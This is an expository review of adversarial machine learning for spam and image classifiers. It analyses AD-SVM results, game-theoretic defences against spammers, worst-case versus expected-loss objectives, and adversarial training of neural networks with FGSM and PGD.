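Two of the datasets were artificial, with two features drawn from normal distributions. The classes lay well apart in one and overlapped in the other. Spambase contains 4,601 emails, 39.4% of them spam, described by 57 features. Webspam contains 350,000 web pages described by 254 features, which count how often each byte value occurs. The training samples were small, about 230 emails and 3,500 web pages.

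The table gives accuracy in per cent for an ordinary SVM and selected versions of AD-SVM. Zhou and colleagues also tested a one-class SVM, which learns the region that a single class occupies, but under attack it never did better than the ordinary SVM.

| Data and classifier | λ = 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Artificial, separated** | | | | | |
| Ordinary SVM | 100.0 | 99.9 | 75.1 | 50.2 | 50.0 |
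| Free-range, Cf = 0.5 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 93.0 | 50.0 |
| Restrained, Cδ = 0.3 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 95.4 | 50.0 |
| **Artificial, overlapping** | | | | | |
| Ordinary SVM | 93.2 | 85.9 | 71.5 | 57.5 | 50.0 |
| Free-range, Cf = 0.1 | 92.8 | 88.4 | 77.1 | 60.9 | 50.0 |
| Restrained, Cξ = 0.5 | 93.5 | 86.0 | 72.1 | 57.8 | 50.0 |
| **Spambase** | | | | | |
| Ordinary SVM | 88.1 | 80.9 | 74.2 | 68.0 | 58.6 |
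| Free-range, Cf = 0.7 | 85.9 | 84.7 | 84.1 | 81.4 | 59.2 |
| Restrained, Cδ = 0.1 | 83.6 | 84.0 | 83.9 | 81.5 | 59.7 |
| **Webspam** | | | | | |
| Ordinary SVM | 87.4 | 76.9 | 64.4 | 53.4 | 42.7 |
| Free-range, Cf = 0.7 | 60.6 | 60.6 | 60.6 | 60.6 | 60.6 |
| Restrained, Cξ = 0.7 | 84.1 | 82.0 | 77.3 | 66.3 | 46.7 |

On spambase, both versions gained more than 13 points over the ordinary SVM at attack strength 0.7. However, preparing for strong attacks reduced accuracy on unattacked email. With Cf = 0.9, it was 82.4%, about 6 points below the ordinary SVM. The restrained model with Cδ = 0.5 gave a better balance, scoring 87.4% without an attack and 80.4% at strength 0.7.

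Small differences in the table mean little, because the ordinary SVM's accuracy varied by up to 2.2 points between runs on the same data at the same attack strength. Zhou and colleagues ran it separately alongside each version of AD-SVM.

### How the simulated attack defeats a linear classifier

A linear score changes in a simple way under this attack:

g(x + λ(x⁻ − x)) = (1 − λ)g(x) + λg(x⁻)

If the malicious example scores a and the innocuous one scores −c, the attack succeeds once λ exceeds a/(a + c). An ordinary SVM puts its boundary midway between two well-separated classes, so a and c are typically equal and the attack starts to work at about λ = 0.5. This closely fits the results on the separated data, where the ordinary SVM scored 75.1% at strength 0.5, about what it would score if it caught half the malicious points and labelled all the innocuous ones correctly.

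AD-SVM moves the boundary towards the innocuous class, which makes c smaller relative to a. If c is a quarter of a, the attack needs a strength above 0.8. For this reason, Kantarcioglu and Xi recommend placing the boundary close to the innocuous class, but not so close that it causes too many false alarms.

The simulated attack is also closer to the training assumptions than its design suggests. If x⁻ lies within the range of every feature, the free-range model allows every displacement λ(x⁻ − x) with λ no larger than Cf. The test at strength 0.7 with Cf = 0.7 therefore uses an attack that the defender prepared for. The attack is also fairly mild, since the simulated attacker does not look for the displacement that would harm the classifier most.

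The restrained model does not fully cover the simulated attack, because a random innocuous example may lie in a different direction from the centroid. But for a linear classifier, moving towards random innocuous examples has the same average effect as moving towards their centroid. With Cξ = 1, the model allows that average movement whenever Cδ ≤ 1 − λ. On the separated data at strength 0.7, accuracy was 95.4% at Cδ = 0.3, which meets this condition, and 75.8% at Cδ = 0.5, which does not. Zhou and colleagues likewise observed that results were best when the assumed severity matched the actual severity. The tests are good evidence that AD-SVM tolerates some error about the attacker's target, but weaker evidence about attacks of a different kind.

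### Checking the claim of robustness at every strength

Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi (2019) write in *A survey of game theoretic approach for adversarial machine learning* that restrained training gives "outstanding overall performance regardless of how severe the real attacks are". The results at strength 1 contradict this, although no classifier could have done well, because each malicious example has become an exact copy of an innocuous one and any rule that accepts the original also accepts the copy. On the artificial data, every classifier scored 50.0%. The attack is also unrealistic by the authors' own reasoning about lost utility, since a spam email with all the features of a legitimate one may no longer advertise anything.

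Those results are still useful, because they make it possible to estimate how often each classifier raises false alarms. If a share p of the test examples is malicious and a classifier wrongly flags a share q of innocuous examples, it also flags about a share q of the malicious copies. Its accuracy at strength 1 should therefore be about:

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Solving for q gives the false alarm rate, and the accuracies at other strengths then give the share of malicious examples caught. The figures below are rough, because a one-point error in accuracy shifts the estimated false alarm rate by about five points.

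| Data and classifier | False alarms | Caught at λ = 0 | Caught at λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase, ordinary SVM | 9% | 84% | 33% |
| Spambase, free-range, Cf = 0.7 | 7% | 74% | 63% |
| Webspam, ordinary SVM | 16% | 89% | 33% |
| Webspam, restrained, Cξ = 0.7 | 34% | 96% | 67% |

AD-SVM caught about twice as much disguised spam as the ordinary SVM on both datasets, but it did worse in a different way on each. On spambase it missed more undisguised spam. On webspam it flagged a third of normal pages, about twice as many as the ordinary SVM, and few search engines or mail providers would accept that rate of false alarms. Accuracy alone doesn't show this difference because it counts both kinds of mistake equally.

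On webspam, the free-range classifier with Cf = 0.7 or 0.9 had an accuracy of 60.6% at every attack strength, which suggests that it gave every page the same label. *On Coresets for Logistic Regression* (2018), which uses a dataset of the same 350,000 pages, gives the share of spam as 61%, so labelling every page spam would score about 60.6%. As with the filter that rejects all mail, the assumed attacker may have been too strong. Training may then set all the weights to zero, leaving only the constant b, whose sign follows the larger class. On the overlapping artificial data, the same two values of Cf similarly gave 50.0% throughout.

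A classifier that labels everything spam is useless, yet it beat the ordinary SVM by 7 points on webspam at strength 0.7. The restrained model scored 66.3% in the same test, which was 13 points above the ordinary SVM but only 6 above labelling everything spam. Comparing a defence only with an undefended classifier can therefore make it look better than it is.

The restrained model gained almost nothing on the overlapping artificial data. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of telling the classes apart, but on the same data the free-range model with Cf = 0.1 gained 5.6 points at attack strength 0.5 and lost 0.4 points without an attack. The restrained formula may be the cause. These tests fixed Cδ at 1, which prevents the assumed attacker from moving any feature whose value has the opposite sign to its target, and the plotted data lie on both sides of zero in both features.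 This would also explain why changing Cξ from 0.1 to 0.9 made hardly any difference. If the formula is the cause, the restrained AD-SVM was close to an ordinary SVM on this dataset, and its lack of losses without an attack is not evidence that its threat model was well chosen.

The evidence for preferring restrained training is mixed. On webspam it clearly did better than free-range training. On spambase and the separated data, the best settings of the two models performed about equally well, and on the overlapping data free-range training protected better. The restrained model's main practical advantage is that a poor choice of parameter usually does less harm, and none of its settings made the classifier give every example the same label.

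### An attacker who searches for weaknesses

The simulated attacker uses no information about the classifier. Suppose the spammer in the four-word example picks a legitimate email at random, which turns out to contain "cheap" and "meeting" and scores −0.5. Moving the spam email halfway towards it lowers the spam's score from 3 to 1.25, so the filter still blocks it. A free-range attacker with Cf = 0.5 who knows the weights can lower the score to −0.25.

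The better attack is easy to find. Biggio and colleagues show that simple gradient descent can find evasion attacks on SVMs, and for a linear classifier the gradient is just the list of weights. AD-SVM trains against the worst displacement its model allows, so it might stay accurate against such an attacker. Zhou and colleagues did not test it against that displacement, so their results don't show how much accuracy would remain.

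The experiments did not alter any real emails or web pages. The attack on spambase shifts all 57 numbers by the same fraction. Three of them are closely linked statistics about capital letters, so a spammer might be unable to write an email that matches the result. Real spammers may have an easier task in other respects. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Spambase* (1999) page, the legitimate messages came from work and personal email, so the word "george" and the area code "650" indicate that a message is not spam. A spammer who knew this could add both without changing the advertisement.

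### Choosing the parameters

Zhou and colleagues advise starting with attack parameters that experts consider plausible and using cross-validation (repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest) to find a baseline that works well across several attack scenarios. The defender then gradually strengthens the assumed attack, by raising Cf or Cξ or lowering Cδ, and stops just before performance deteriorates. For the restrained model, the defender can fix either Cδ or Cξ at 1 and adjust only the other. Cross-validation on the original data can help decide which to adjust.

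The suggested rules of thumb are a Cf of at most 0.3 for free-range training, and a Cδ of at most 0.5 or a Cξ of at least 0.5 for restrained training. These do not work equally well everywhere. On unattacked webspam data, Cf = 0.3 reduced accuracy from 87.4% to 76.0%. On the separated data at attack strength 0.7, Cf = 0.3 gave 64.1% accuracy, compared with 93.0% for Cf = 0.5. Within the recommended range for Cδ, accuracy on unattacked separated data varied from 100% at 0.5 to 87.8% at 0.1.

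The procedure also doesn't define deterioration for cases where a stronger setting helps against severe attacks but hurts against mild ones. Any definition would require an assumption about how likely each attack strength is. A later method by Zhou and Kantarcioglu, described in the 2019 survey by Zhou and colleagues, trains classifiers for several types of attacker and picks among them at random, with probabilities derived from a game between the defender and those attackers.

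A single parameter for all features is often too crude. Zhou and colleagues allow Cf, Cδ and Cξ to take a separate value for each feature, so a defender can mark features that an attacker cannot change. Even with separate values, the free-range model cannot represent an attacker who can add objects to a file but not remove them, because it always permits movement in both directions. A defender could give each feature separate upward and downward limits, and the optimisation problem would remain convex.

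### Later robust SVMs and curved boundaries

Later work on robust SVMs often drops what distinguishes AD-SVM. In *Gap Safe Screening Rules for Fast Training of Robust Support Vector Machines* (2026), every training example, innocuous or malicious, has a ball of possible changes around it. This narrows the margin between the classes, with no deliberate shift towards the innocuous side. *Fast and Scalable Adversarial Training of Kernel SVM via Doubly Stochastic Gradients* (Wu, Hu and Gu, 2021) likewise presents AD-SVM's training problem with an ℓ2 ball around every example, although AD-SVM's original limits on changes depend on feature ranges or an innocuous target.

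Their own aim was to extend adversarial training to kernel SVMs. AD-SVM's use of duality relies on a score that is linear in the input, and among a kernel's transformed features a simple ball of input changes turns into an irregular shape. Wu and colleagues enclose that shape in a larger ball. For kernels that depend only on the distance between two inputs and decrease with it, k(r), an input change of length ε moves the transformed features by at most

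√(2k(0) − 2k(ε))

With k(r) = exp(−r²), an input change of 0.5 gives a ball of radius 0.67. Training against the whole ball has the same closed form as the linear ℓ2 case, but it also covers some changes that no input could produce. Wu and colleagues tested the method with attacks that search for a model's weaknesses, including gradient-based ones, and reported that it stayed robust.

Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, compared kernel methods with neural networks on images and tabular data. They used strong gradient-based attacks on the images and added gradient-free attacks to check for gradient masking. Kernel classifiers without adversarial training were consistently more robust than ordinarily trained neural networks, in some cases by 40 percentage points with similar clean accuracy. Exact adversarial training of a kernel classifier is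 non-convex, so they derived a convex approximation for two classes, which made the classifiers even more robust. An earlier study by Wang had found that SVMs with linear and Gaussian kernels were not robust, but Yadav and colleagues found that Gaussian kernels can be robust when properly tuned.

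## Choosing between worst-case and expected loss

To choose a setting for AD-SVM, a defender has to decide how much mild and severe attacks should each count.

### Three objectives

Let L(f, a) be the expected loss of classifier f under attack a, where one of the possible attacks is to do nothing. Worst-case training picks the classifier that minimises

max over a of L(f, a)

Expected-loss training needs a prior π, which gives each attack a probability, and minimises

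Σₐ π(a)·L(f, a)

A game-theoretic objective gives the attacker interests of their own. Let U(f, a) be what the attacker gains from attack a on classifier f, minus what the attack costs. The attacker chooses the attack a*(f) with the largest U, and the defender minimises

L(f, a*(f))

If the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses, a*(f) is the worst attack, and training against it is worst-case training. Often the attacker's gain differs from the defender's loss. In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, Brückner and Scheffer (2011) give the example of a fraudster who wants to profit from stolen account details, which conflicts with an email provider's aim of catching spam with almost no false alarms but isn't its exact opposite. Kantarcioglu and Xi call worst-case solutions "too pessimistic" because they ignore the attacker's motives.

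A low worst-case loss guarantees a low expected loss under every prior over the same attacks, because an average cannot exceed a maximum. The reverse guarantee is weak, because the loss on an attack with probability π(a) can be as large as the expected loss divided by π(a).

### A worked choice of Cf

Zhou and colleagues' results on well-separated artificial data show how the first two objectives can lead to different choices. The parameter Cf sets how far the assumed free-range attacker can move each feature. The weights in the table are an invented prior for a defender who expects mostly unattacked data.

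| | No attack | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | Lowest accuracy | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 | | |
| Cf = 0.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.887 | 0.512 | 0.512 | 0.9906 |
| Cf = 0.3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.641 | 0.641 | 0.9963 |
| Cf = 0.5 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.930 | 0.930 | 0.9953 |
| Cf = 0.7 | 0.882 | 0.886 | 0.890 | 0.891 | 0.882 | 0.8826 |

Cf = 0.5 is the better choice by worst-case error, while Cf = 0.3 is better by weighted average error. With Cf = 0.3 the expected error is only 0.0037, but the error at attack strength 0.7 is 0.359, a serious weakness that the average does not reveal. An expected error of 0.0037 is compatible with an error of up to 0.37 on an attack with a weight of 0.01.

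Suppose the only alternatives are no attack and an attack of strength 0.7, which has probability p. Choosing Cf = 0.5 costs 0.004 in accuracy when there is no attack and gains 0.289 when there is one. It is the better choice when

0.289p > 0.004(1 − p)

which means when p is above about 1.4%. The published accuracies have three decimal places, so rounding alone could put the threshold anywhere between 1.0% and 1.5%.

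The worst case also depends heavily on which attacks are on the list. If the defender adds the attack of strength 1, which no classifier can withstand, every setting has the same worst-case score of 0.500, including Cf = 0.9, which scores 0.500 even without an attack. A weighted average would still rank the settings. The defender could also measure how far each setting falls short of the best one for each attack, then choose the setting with the smallest maximum shortfall. This method favours Cf = 0.5, whose maximum shortfall is 0.004, compared with 0.289 for Cf = 0.3.

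### A spammer who counts the cost

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) gives both the classifier and the attacker explicit costs and benefits. The classifier is naive Bayes, a common spam filter that treats words as independent and adds up each word's evidence for or against spam. The attacker pays for every change to an email and earns a fixed amount if it gets through. For each spam email that the filter would block, the attacker finds the cheapest set of changes that would get it through, and makes them only if they cost less than the email would earn.

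The defender then works backwards. On receiving an email x′, the defender asks which original spam emails a rational attacker would have turned into x′, and adds up their probabilities:

P(x′ | spam, after attack) = Σ P(x | spam), over all x that the attacker would send as x′

An innocent-looking email is more likely to be spam if it is the easiest disguise for many common spam emails. The classifier labels the email based on this probability and how harmful each kind of mistake would be.

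Dalvi and colleagues tested their adversary-aware filter on a linguistics mailing list with 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. The simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each email. When blocking a legitimate message was weighted ten times as heavily as missing a spam one, naive Bayes missed 94 spam messages without an attack and all 481 with one. The adversary-aware filter missed 93 under attack and blocked no legitimate messages. When the spammer could instead replace words with synonyms, the adversary-aware filter missed 164 spam messages, compared with 408 for naive Bayes.

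These results are for a defender who knew the attacker's costs, earnings and method exactly. An error in any of them can do serious harm. Suppose the spammer in the four-word example pays 1 for each changed word and earns 5 per delivered email. Two changes are enough to disguise the email containing "cheap" and "pills", so a rational spammer would always make them. The formula therefore assigns zero probability to this spam arriving undisguised, and the adversary-aware filter accepts it if it does. Dalvi and colleagues observe that this reasoning can reduce false alarms, because it clears legitimate emails that the ordinary filter had blocked. But it also lets through spam from a careless spammer, or from one for whom changing words costs more than the defender thought. If the defender instead puts the spammer's earnings at 1.5, the formula rules out the two-word disguise, and the filter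 treats an email that uses it as less suspicious than it should.

The method also assumes that the attacker is responding to the ordinary filter and does not know about the improved one. Dalvi and colleagues let the two sides take turns, with the spammer retraining a naive Bayes model on the current filter's decisions in each round. The game never settled, because spammers added words that looked legitimate, the filter learned to associate those words with spam, the spammers dropped them, and the words came to look legitimate again. The filter's performance alternated between two levels, but it beat plain naive Bayes in every round.

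### Responding to a published classifier

In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a choice and the other responds after seeing it. Brückner and Scheffer have the defender publish a classifier and the senders of email respond. In the simplest version, a sender wants a low spam score and pays for the squared distance that an email moves. With ρ as the price of change, the sender minimises

g(x′) + (ρ/2)‖x′ − x‖²

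Against a linear classifier, the attacker's best response is x′ = x − w/ρ, which lowers the score by ‖w‖²/ρ. An attacker with a fixed ℓ2 budget ε lowers it by ε‖w‖. Doubling the weights therefore doubles the drop in score from the fixed-budget attacker but quadruples the drop from the first attacker, who changes the input more when the weights are larger.

This model treats all senders as one player, so legitimate emails shift as well. Training then becomes an SVM problem with a required margin of 1 + ‖w‖²/ρ for spam and 1 − ‖w‖²/ρ for legitimate mail. A more realistic version replaces the score with log(1 + e^g(x′)), which is close to zero for any email that passes the filter by a wide margin, so legitimate senders have little reason to change their emails. In one test with a low penalty for changes, the model altered an average of 32 words per spam email and 3 per legitimate one.

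The defender has to know what the senders want and what penalty they face for changing an input, and has to trust them to act accordingly. Suppose the classifier has weights (2, 1) and a malicious input has a score of 3. If the penalty is ρ = 5, as the defender assumes, the attacker lowers the score to 2 and the hinge loss stays at zero. If the true penalty is ρ = 1, the score falls to −2 and the loss is 3.

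These games are also hard to solve, because every candidate classifier requires recalculating the attacker's response. Brückner and Scheffer make the problem manageable by letting features take any value. Li and Vorobeychik (2018) object that this does not suit binary features, such as whether a word is present, and that the method strongly restricts the loss function and the attacker's costs.

Kantarcioglu and Xi reverse the order of play. Their attacker first chooses how to transform malicious objects, and the defender then trains the best classifier against that transformation. Brückner and Scheffer think this order contradicts the usual picture of an adversary, since the defender sees the attack before choosing. The order is more useful for judging a detector's long-run performance if the defender keeps retraining it. In one example, Kantarcioglu and Xi compare three features. The attacker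 can disguise the feature that best separates the classes before any attack without penalty, and it ends up with the highest error, 23%. The feature with the largest penalty for disguise has an error of 16%. The feature with the lowest error, 13%, is intermediate in both respects, so a defender who considered only initial accuracy or only the penalty would have chosen the wrong feature.

### Choosing at the same time

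The Stackelberg model does not fit well when a company keeps its filter secret. In *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012) assume that each side chooses without seeing the other's choice. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither side can gain by changing only its own.

They list four conditions under which it is rational for an attacker to play the equilibrium:

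- both sides choose simultaneously;
- each knows the other's costs and options;
- both act rationally;
- there is only one equilibrium.

If there are several equilibria and the two sides aim for different ones, the result can be arbitrarily bad for either. An earlier theorem by Brückner and Scheffer about when the equilibrium is unique had a flawed proof, as Kanzow discovered, and the 2012 paper replaces it. For a Nash version of logistic regression that weights all emails equally, the equilibrium is guaranteed to be unique if the defender's penalty on large weights multiplied by the attacker's penalty for changing emails is at least 1. To meet this condition, the defender needs a larger penalty when the attacker's is smaller. In experiments, the equilibrium still appeared to be unique when the product was 1/4, but at 1/8 or less some runs failed to converge or moved towards different equilibria.

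Brückner and colleagues also measured how Nash logistic regression performs when the assumed attack does not happen. They compared it with ordinary logistic regression on four email collections, using both unaltered mail and mail altered by a simulated attacker who follows the equilibrium. The scores are F-measures, which combine the share of spam that the filter catches with the share of flagged emails that are spam. The last column uses the expected-loss calculation from the Cf example to show roughly how likely the attack has to be before the Nash filter is the better choice. These figures are approximate because F-measures do not average as exactly as accuracies do.

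| Email collection | Unaltered: ordinary | Unaltered: Nash | Attacked: ordinary | Attacked: Nash | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email provider | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.925 | 72% |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.958 | 0.976 | 14% |
| Private mail | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.903 | 0.912 | 65% |
| TREC 2007 | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.961 | 14% |

On the provider's mail, the Nash filter is worth using only if the attack is much more likely than not. On the mailing lists, it protects against the attack and adds little loss if none occurs.

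Real spammers may follow neither pattern, so both papers also trained filters on 400 old emails and tested them on later mail, which in some collections covered several years. Brückner and Scheffer divided the later mail into 80 batches and counted those in which two filters differed by a statistically significant amount. The Stackelberg filter with the more realistic sender beat the ordinary SVM in 69 batches and lost in 6. It beat a worst-case version of the same game by 48 to 9 and was about level with Nash logistic regression, at 16 to 14. This is the best evidence here for modelling the attacker's interests, because the spam was real. But the advantage shrank as the training set grew, and it was small on TREC 2007, which spans only a few months, so some of it may come from better use of scarce data rather than from anticipating spammers.

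The attacker's penalty for changing emails proved very hard to estimate. Brückner and colleagues tried to tune it on emails newer than the training set but older than the test set. It made almost no difference on those emails, though it mattered on the test emails. They concluded that it is difficult to estimate without labelled examples of the future mail or some other knowledge of the attacker.

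### Uncertainty about the attacker's costs

A defender who does not know the attacker's cost function exactly can put a prior on its parameters. *Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems* (Großhans, Sawade and colleagues, 2013) does this for regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a class, and gives conditions under which the game between learner and attacker has a unique equilibrium.

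For a classifier that the defender publishes first, the same idea leads to the objective

Σ_θ π(θ)·L(f, a*(f, θ))

where θ is a type of attacker and a*(f, θ) is that type's best response. In the example with weights (2, 1), suppose that nine attackers in ten have ρ = 5 and one in ten has ρ = 1. The common type causes no loss and the rare type causes a loss of 3, so the expected loss is 0.3. A defender who simply used the average price, 4.6, would predict a score of 1.9 and no loss at all. Cheap attacks do disproportionate damage, and averaging the price hides them.

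The Bayesian defender needs a distribution over the attacker's possible costs rather than their exact values. An attacker type assigned zero probability has no influence on training. The method also assumes that every attacker type responds rationally.

### Between the average and the worst case

Several objectives fall between an average over changes to an input and the worst change. The mildest replaces the attacker with random noise and minimises the expected loss:

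E[ loss(f(x + δ), y) ], with δ drawn from a fixed distribution

Random noise is a weak substitute for an attacker when there are many features. The worst change of length ε moves a linear score by ε‖w‖, where w is the weight vector. A change of the same length in a random direction typically moves it by about ε‖w‖/√d, where d is the number of features. For a 784-pixel image, the worst change moves the score about 28 times as far.

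Ginodi narrows this gap by letting an adversary choose the shape of the noise. Each training example becomes a Gaussian distribution with a limit on its total variance, and training minimises the expected hinge loss under the most harmful distribution. For a linear classifier, that distribution puts all its variance at right angles to the boundary. With weights (2, 1), a score of 3 and a total variance of 1, the expected loss is 0.08 if the noise is spread evenly over both features and 0.23 if the adversary puts it all in the most harmful direction. The resulting classifiers did as well as ordinary SVMs and sometimes slightly better. Ginodi notes that a defender may be able to estimate the noise variance from knowing the application, which is plausible for a faulty sensor but less so for a spammer.

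Another approach keeps the random changes but gives the harmful ones more weight. Rice and colleagues proposed this objective in 2021:

( E[ loss^q ] )^(1/q)

The q-norm of the loss over random changes to the input is an objective between expected and worst-case loss. It is calculated by raising each loss to the power q, averaging the results and taking the q-th root. With q = 1 it is the ordinary average, and as q grows it approaches the worst case. If one random change in a hundred causes a loss of 3 and the others cause none, the objective is 0.03 for q = 1, 0.3 for q = 2 and 1.9 for q = 10, compared with a worst case of 3.

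Probabilistic robustness, which Robey and colleagues introduced in 2022, ignores a small share α of the changes and minimises the largest loss among the rest. In the same example, the objective is 3 if α is zero and 0 if α is 5%. This approach suits natural variation, where a rare failure may be tolerable and preparing for it would reduce accuracy everywhere else. It suits evasion much less well, because an attacker who can search will look for the one change in a hundred that works.

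Distributionally robust optimisation applies the worst case to probabilities. It minimises

max over Q near P of E_Q[ loss ]

where P is the defender's estimate of the distribution and Q is any distribution sufficiently close to it. The classifier of Lanckriet and colleagues, which guards against every distribution with a given mean and covariance, is an early example.

A defender can treat a prior over attacks in the same way. In the Cf example, moving a third of a percentage point of probability from "no attack" to strength 0.7 changes the choice of Cf from 0.3 to 0.5. A defender who thinks the prior could be wrong by even that much, and wants to guard against the error, should choose Cf = 0.5. The defender must then also guess how large a neighbourhood around the prior to consider.

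### Attackers who move to what the prior neglects

The main objection to expected loss is that relying on a prior can make the prior wrong. A defender might take the weights in the Cf example from past records, in which strong attacks were rare, and deploy the classifier with Cf = 0.3. If half the test examples are malicious and the errors are all missed attacks, about 72% of malicious examples get through at strength 0.7, compared with 14% for Cf = 0.5. Attackers who discover this have an incentive to use stronger attacks, which soon makes the weight of 0.01 out of date. Dalvi and colleagues' spammers adapt in the same way, dropping a word once the filter has learned it.

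The prior over attacks should depend on the classifier, so π(a) becomes π(a | f). Game models make this dependence explicit, usually by assuming that every attacker immediately finds the best response. Worst-case training does not require predicting the attackers' response, because its guarantee holds whichever listed attack they switch to.

But a worst-case defender has to choose which attacks to include in the set, and Zhou and colleagues describe estimating how far malicious data will move as "an educated guess". The defender then treats whichever attack in the set does the most harm as certain to happen, and gives no weight to attacks outside it. Attackers can also switch to attacks outside the set, and enlarging the set to stop them can make the classifier useless, as with Cf = 0.9.

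How quickly attackers adapt therefore matters more than whether the defender's assumptions are expressed as a set or a prior. A spammer who can test messages against a free email account will soon find a neglected attack, so a prior based on last year's spam offers little protection. An attacker who gets only one attempt, or who reuses an old tool against many targets, may never find it. The break-even probability is useful in such cases because the defender doesn't need to specify a full prior. To choose between the two settings of Cf, the defender only has to judge whether attacks of strength 0.7 will make up more than about 1.4% of cases once the classifier is in use.

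## Neural networks and attacks that search differently

The exact formulas for the worst change to a linear score do not apply to most neural networks. Each layer of a network computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, then applies a non-linear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. With several such layers, the loss can rise and fall many times within one perturbation set, so training prepares the network for a particular search method as well as a particular perturbation set.

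### Adversarial training as an algorithm

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014, takes a single step based on ∇, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input:

δ = ε·sign(∇ loss(f(x), y))

The fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by the full budget ε in whichever direction raises the loss. This is the worst possible ℓ∞ change within that budget for a linear classifier, but for a neural network it is close to the worst only if the loss is nearly linear across the whole perturbation set.

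Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes N smaller steps of size α and recalculates the gradient after each one. If a pixel has moved by more than ε, the method returns it to the limit:

δ ← clip(δ + α·sign(∇ loss(f(x + δ), y)), −ε, ε)

An attacker can run PGD from several random starting points and keep the most harmful result. Adversarial training puts one of these attacks inside the ordinary training loop:

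1. Take a small batch of training examples.
2. Attack each example, using the network's current weights.
3. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked examples, then go on to the next batch.

With an N-step attack, this takes roughly N times as long as ordinary training. The third step relies on Danskin's theorem, which implies that the gradient at the worst change can be used to reduce the worst-case loss. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum. ReLU networks satisfy neither condition, but Mądry and colleagues found that the method still steadily reduced the loss under attack.

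Madry and colleagues also examined how much PGD's starting point matters. For each of five images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, they ran PGD from 100,000 random points. The runs ended at many different peaks in the loss, all of similar height. They conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better, so a network that withstands PGD should withstand all such attacks. They acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist.

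Longer searches within the same set found more errors. The MNIST network, trained against 40 steps, had a robust accuracy of 93.2% against 40 steps from one starting point and 89.3% against 100 steps with 20 restarts. The CIFAR-10 network, trained against 7 steps with a budget of 8 out of 255 brightness levels, had a robust accuracy of 50.0% against 7 steps and 45.8% against 20. Very small networks trained with PGD failed to learn and gave every image the same label, as AD-SVM apparently did on webspam.

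### Two ways to lower the training loss

Write A(x, f) for the change that the attack finds for input x and network f. Adversarial training minimises

E[ loss(f(x + A(x, f)), y) ]

The training loss on the attack's examples is at most the adversarial risk, and the two are equal only if the attack always finds the worst change. The weights affect both the loss and the attack. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) point out in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that training can therefore lower this loss in two ways. The network can become robust, or it can develop a loss surface on which the attack misses harmful changes. The second outcome is called gradient masking, and it cannot be distinguished from robustness by the training loss alone.

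Suppose an attacker may add up to 1 to a single feature, and adding δ gives a loss of 12δ(1 − δ). The slope at δ = 0 is positive, so FGSM jumps to δ = 1, where the loss is zero. PGD with steps of 0.25 stops at δ = 0.5, where the loss is 3. Training only against FGSM minimises the loss at δ = 1, which does not require lowering the peak at δ = 0.5.

Tramèr and colleagues found this kind of masking in an Inception v3 network that earlier researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The training attack was a variant of FGSM that pushes each image towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. The table gives error rates in per cent, all with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/256.

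| Attack | Ordinary network | Network trained on one-step attacks |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 69.6 | 26.6 |
| One step, calculated on another network | 43.8 | 36.3 |
| Two steps | 86.3 | 58.3 |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0 | 64.8 |

An attack calculated on a different network (Inception v4) did more damage to the adversarially trained network than the same attack calculated on that network itself. Replacing the first of two gradient steps with a random one also made the attack stronger, so the gradient at the original image was worse than a random direction. The gradients were on average larger than in the ordinary network, but the loss surface curved so sharply near each image that they pointed in the wrong direction.

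### The sudden collapse of one-step training

One-step attacks are attractive for training because they take little compute. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) showed that their success in training depends on small details. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 and tested them using 50-step PGD with ten random restarts.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) |
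|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.2 | 0.0 |
| The same, stopped early | 71.1 | 38.9 |
| FGSM from a random point, step ε | 85.3 | 44.0 |
| FGSM from a random point, step 1.25ε | 83.8 | 46.1 |
| FGSM from a random point, step 2ε | 86.1 | 0.0 |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.5 | 50.7 |

The perturbation set is the same in every row. The network that failed completely under attack scored almost the same on unattacked images as one that kept 44% accuracy under attack, so clean accuracy does not indicate whether a network will fail. In Wong and colleagues' comparison, one-step training from a random point was nearly five points worse than PGD training, although they describe it as equally effective. It took 12 minutes instead of 69.

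In catastrophic overfitting, a reasonably robust network undergoing one-step training drops to 0% accuracy under PGD, even on the training images, within a couple of passes through the training data. A defender can detect the drop by running five-step PGD on a single batch after each pass, and can then go back to the last good version. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) describes the same signal in terms of loss. FGSM and PGD cause similar losses early in one-step training but very different ones once gradient masking begins, whereas the two losses stay close under PGD training.

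Researchers disagree about the cause of the collapse. Wong and colleagues suggest that the training attacks lack variety. FGSM from the original image changes each pixel by −ε, 0 or +ε, so the network may learn to resist only those values, and PGD attacks on their collapsed network did tend to use values in between. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports evidence against this explanation: ten-step PGD training reached 50.5% robust accuracy in its standard form and 50.6% in a form modified to test the variety hypothesis. The paper instead suggests that a random start helps because it makes the total change smaller on average, and a linear approximation is more accurate over shorter distances. A random start did not prevent collapse at larger budgets.

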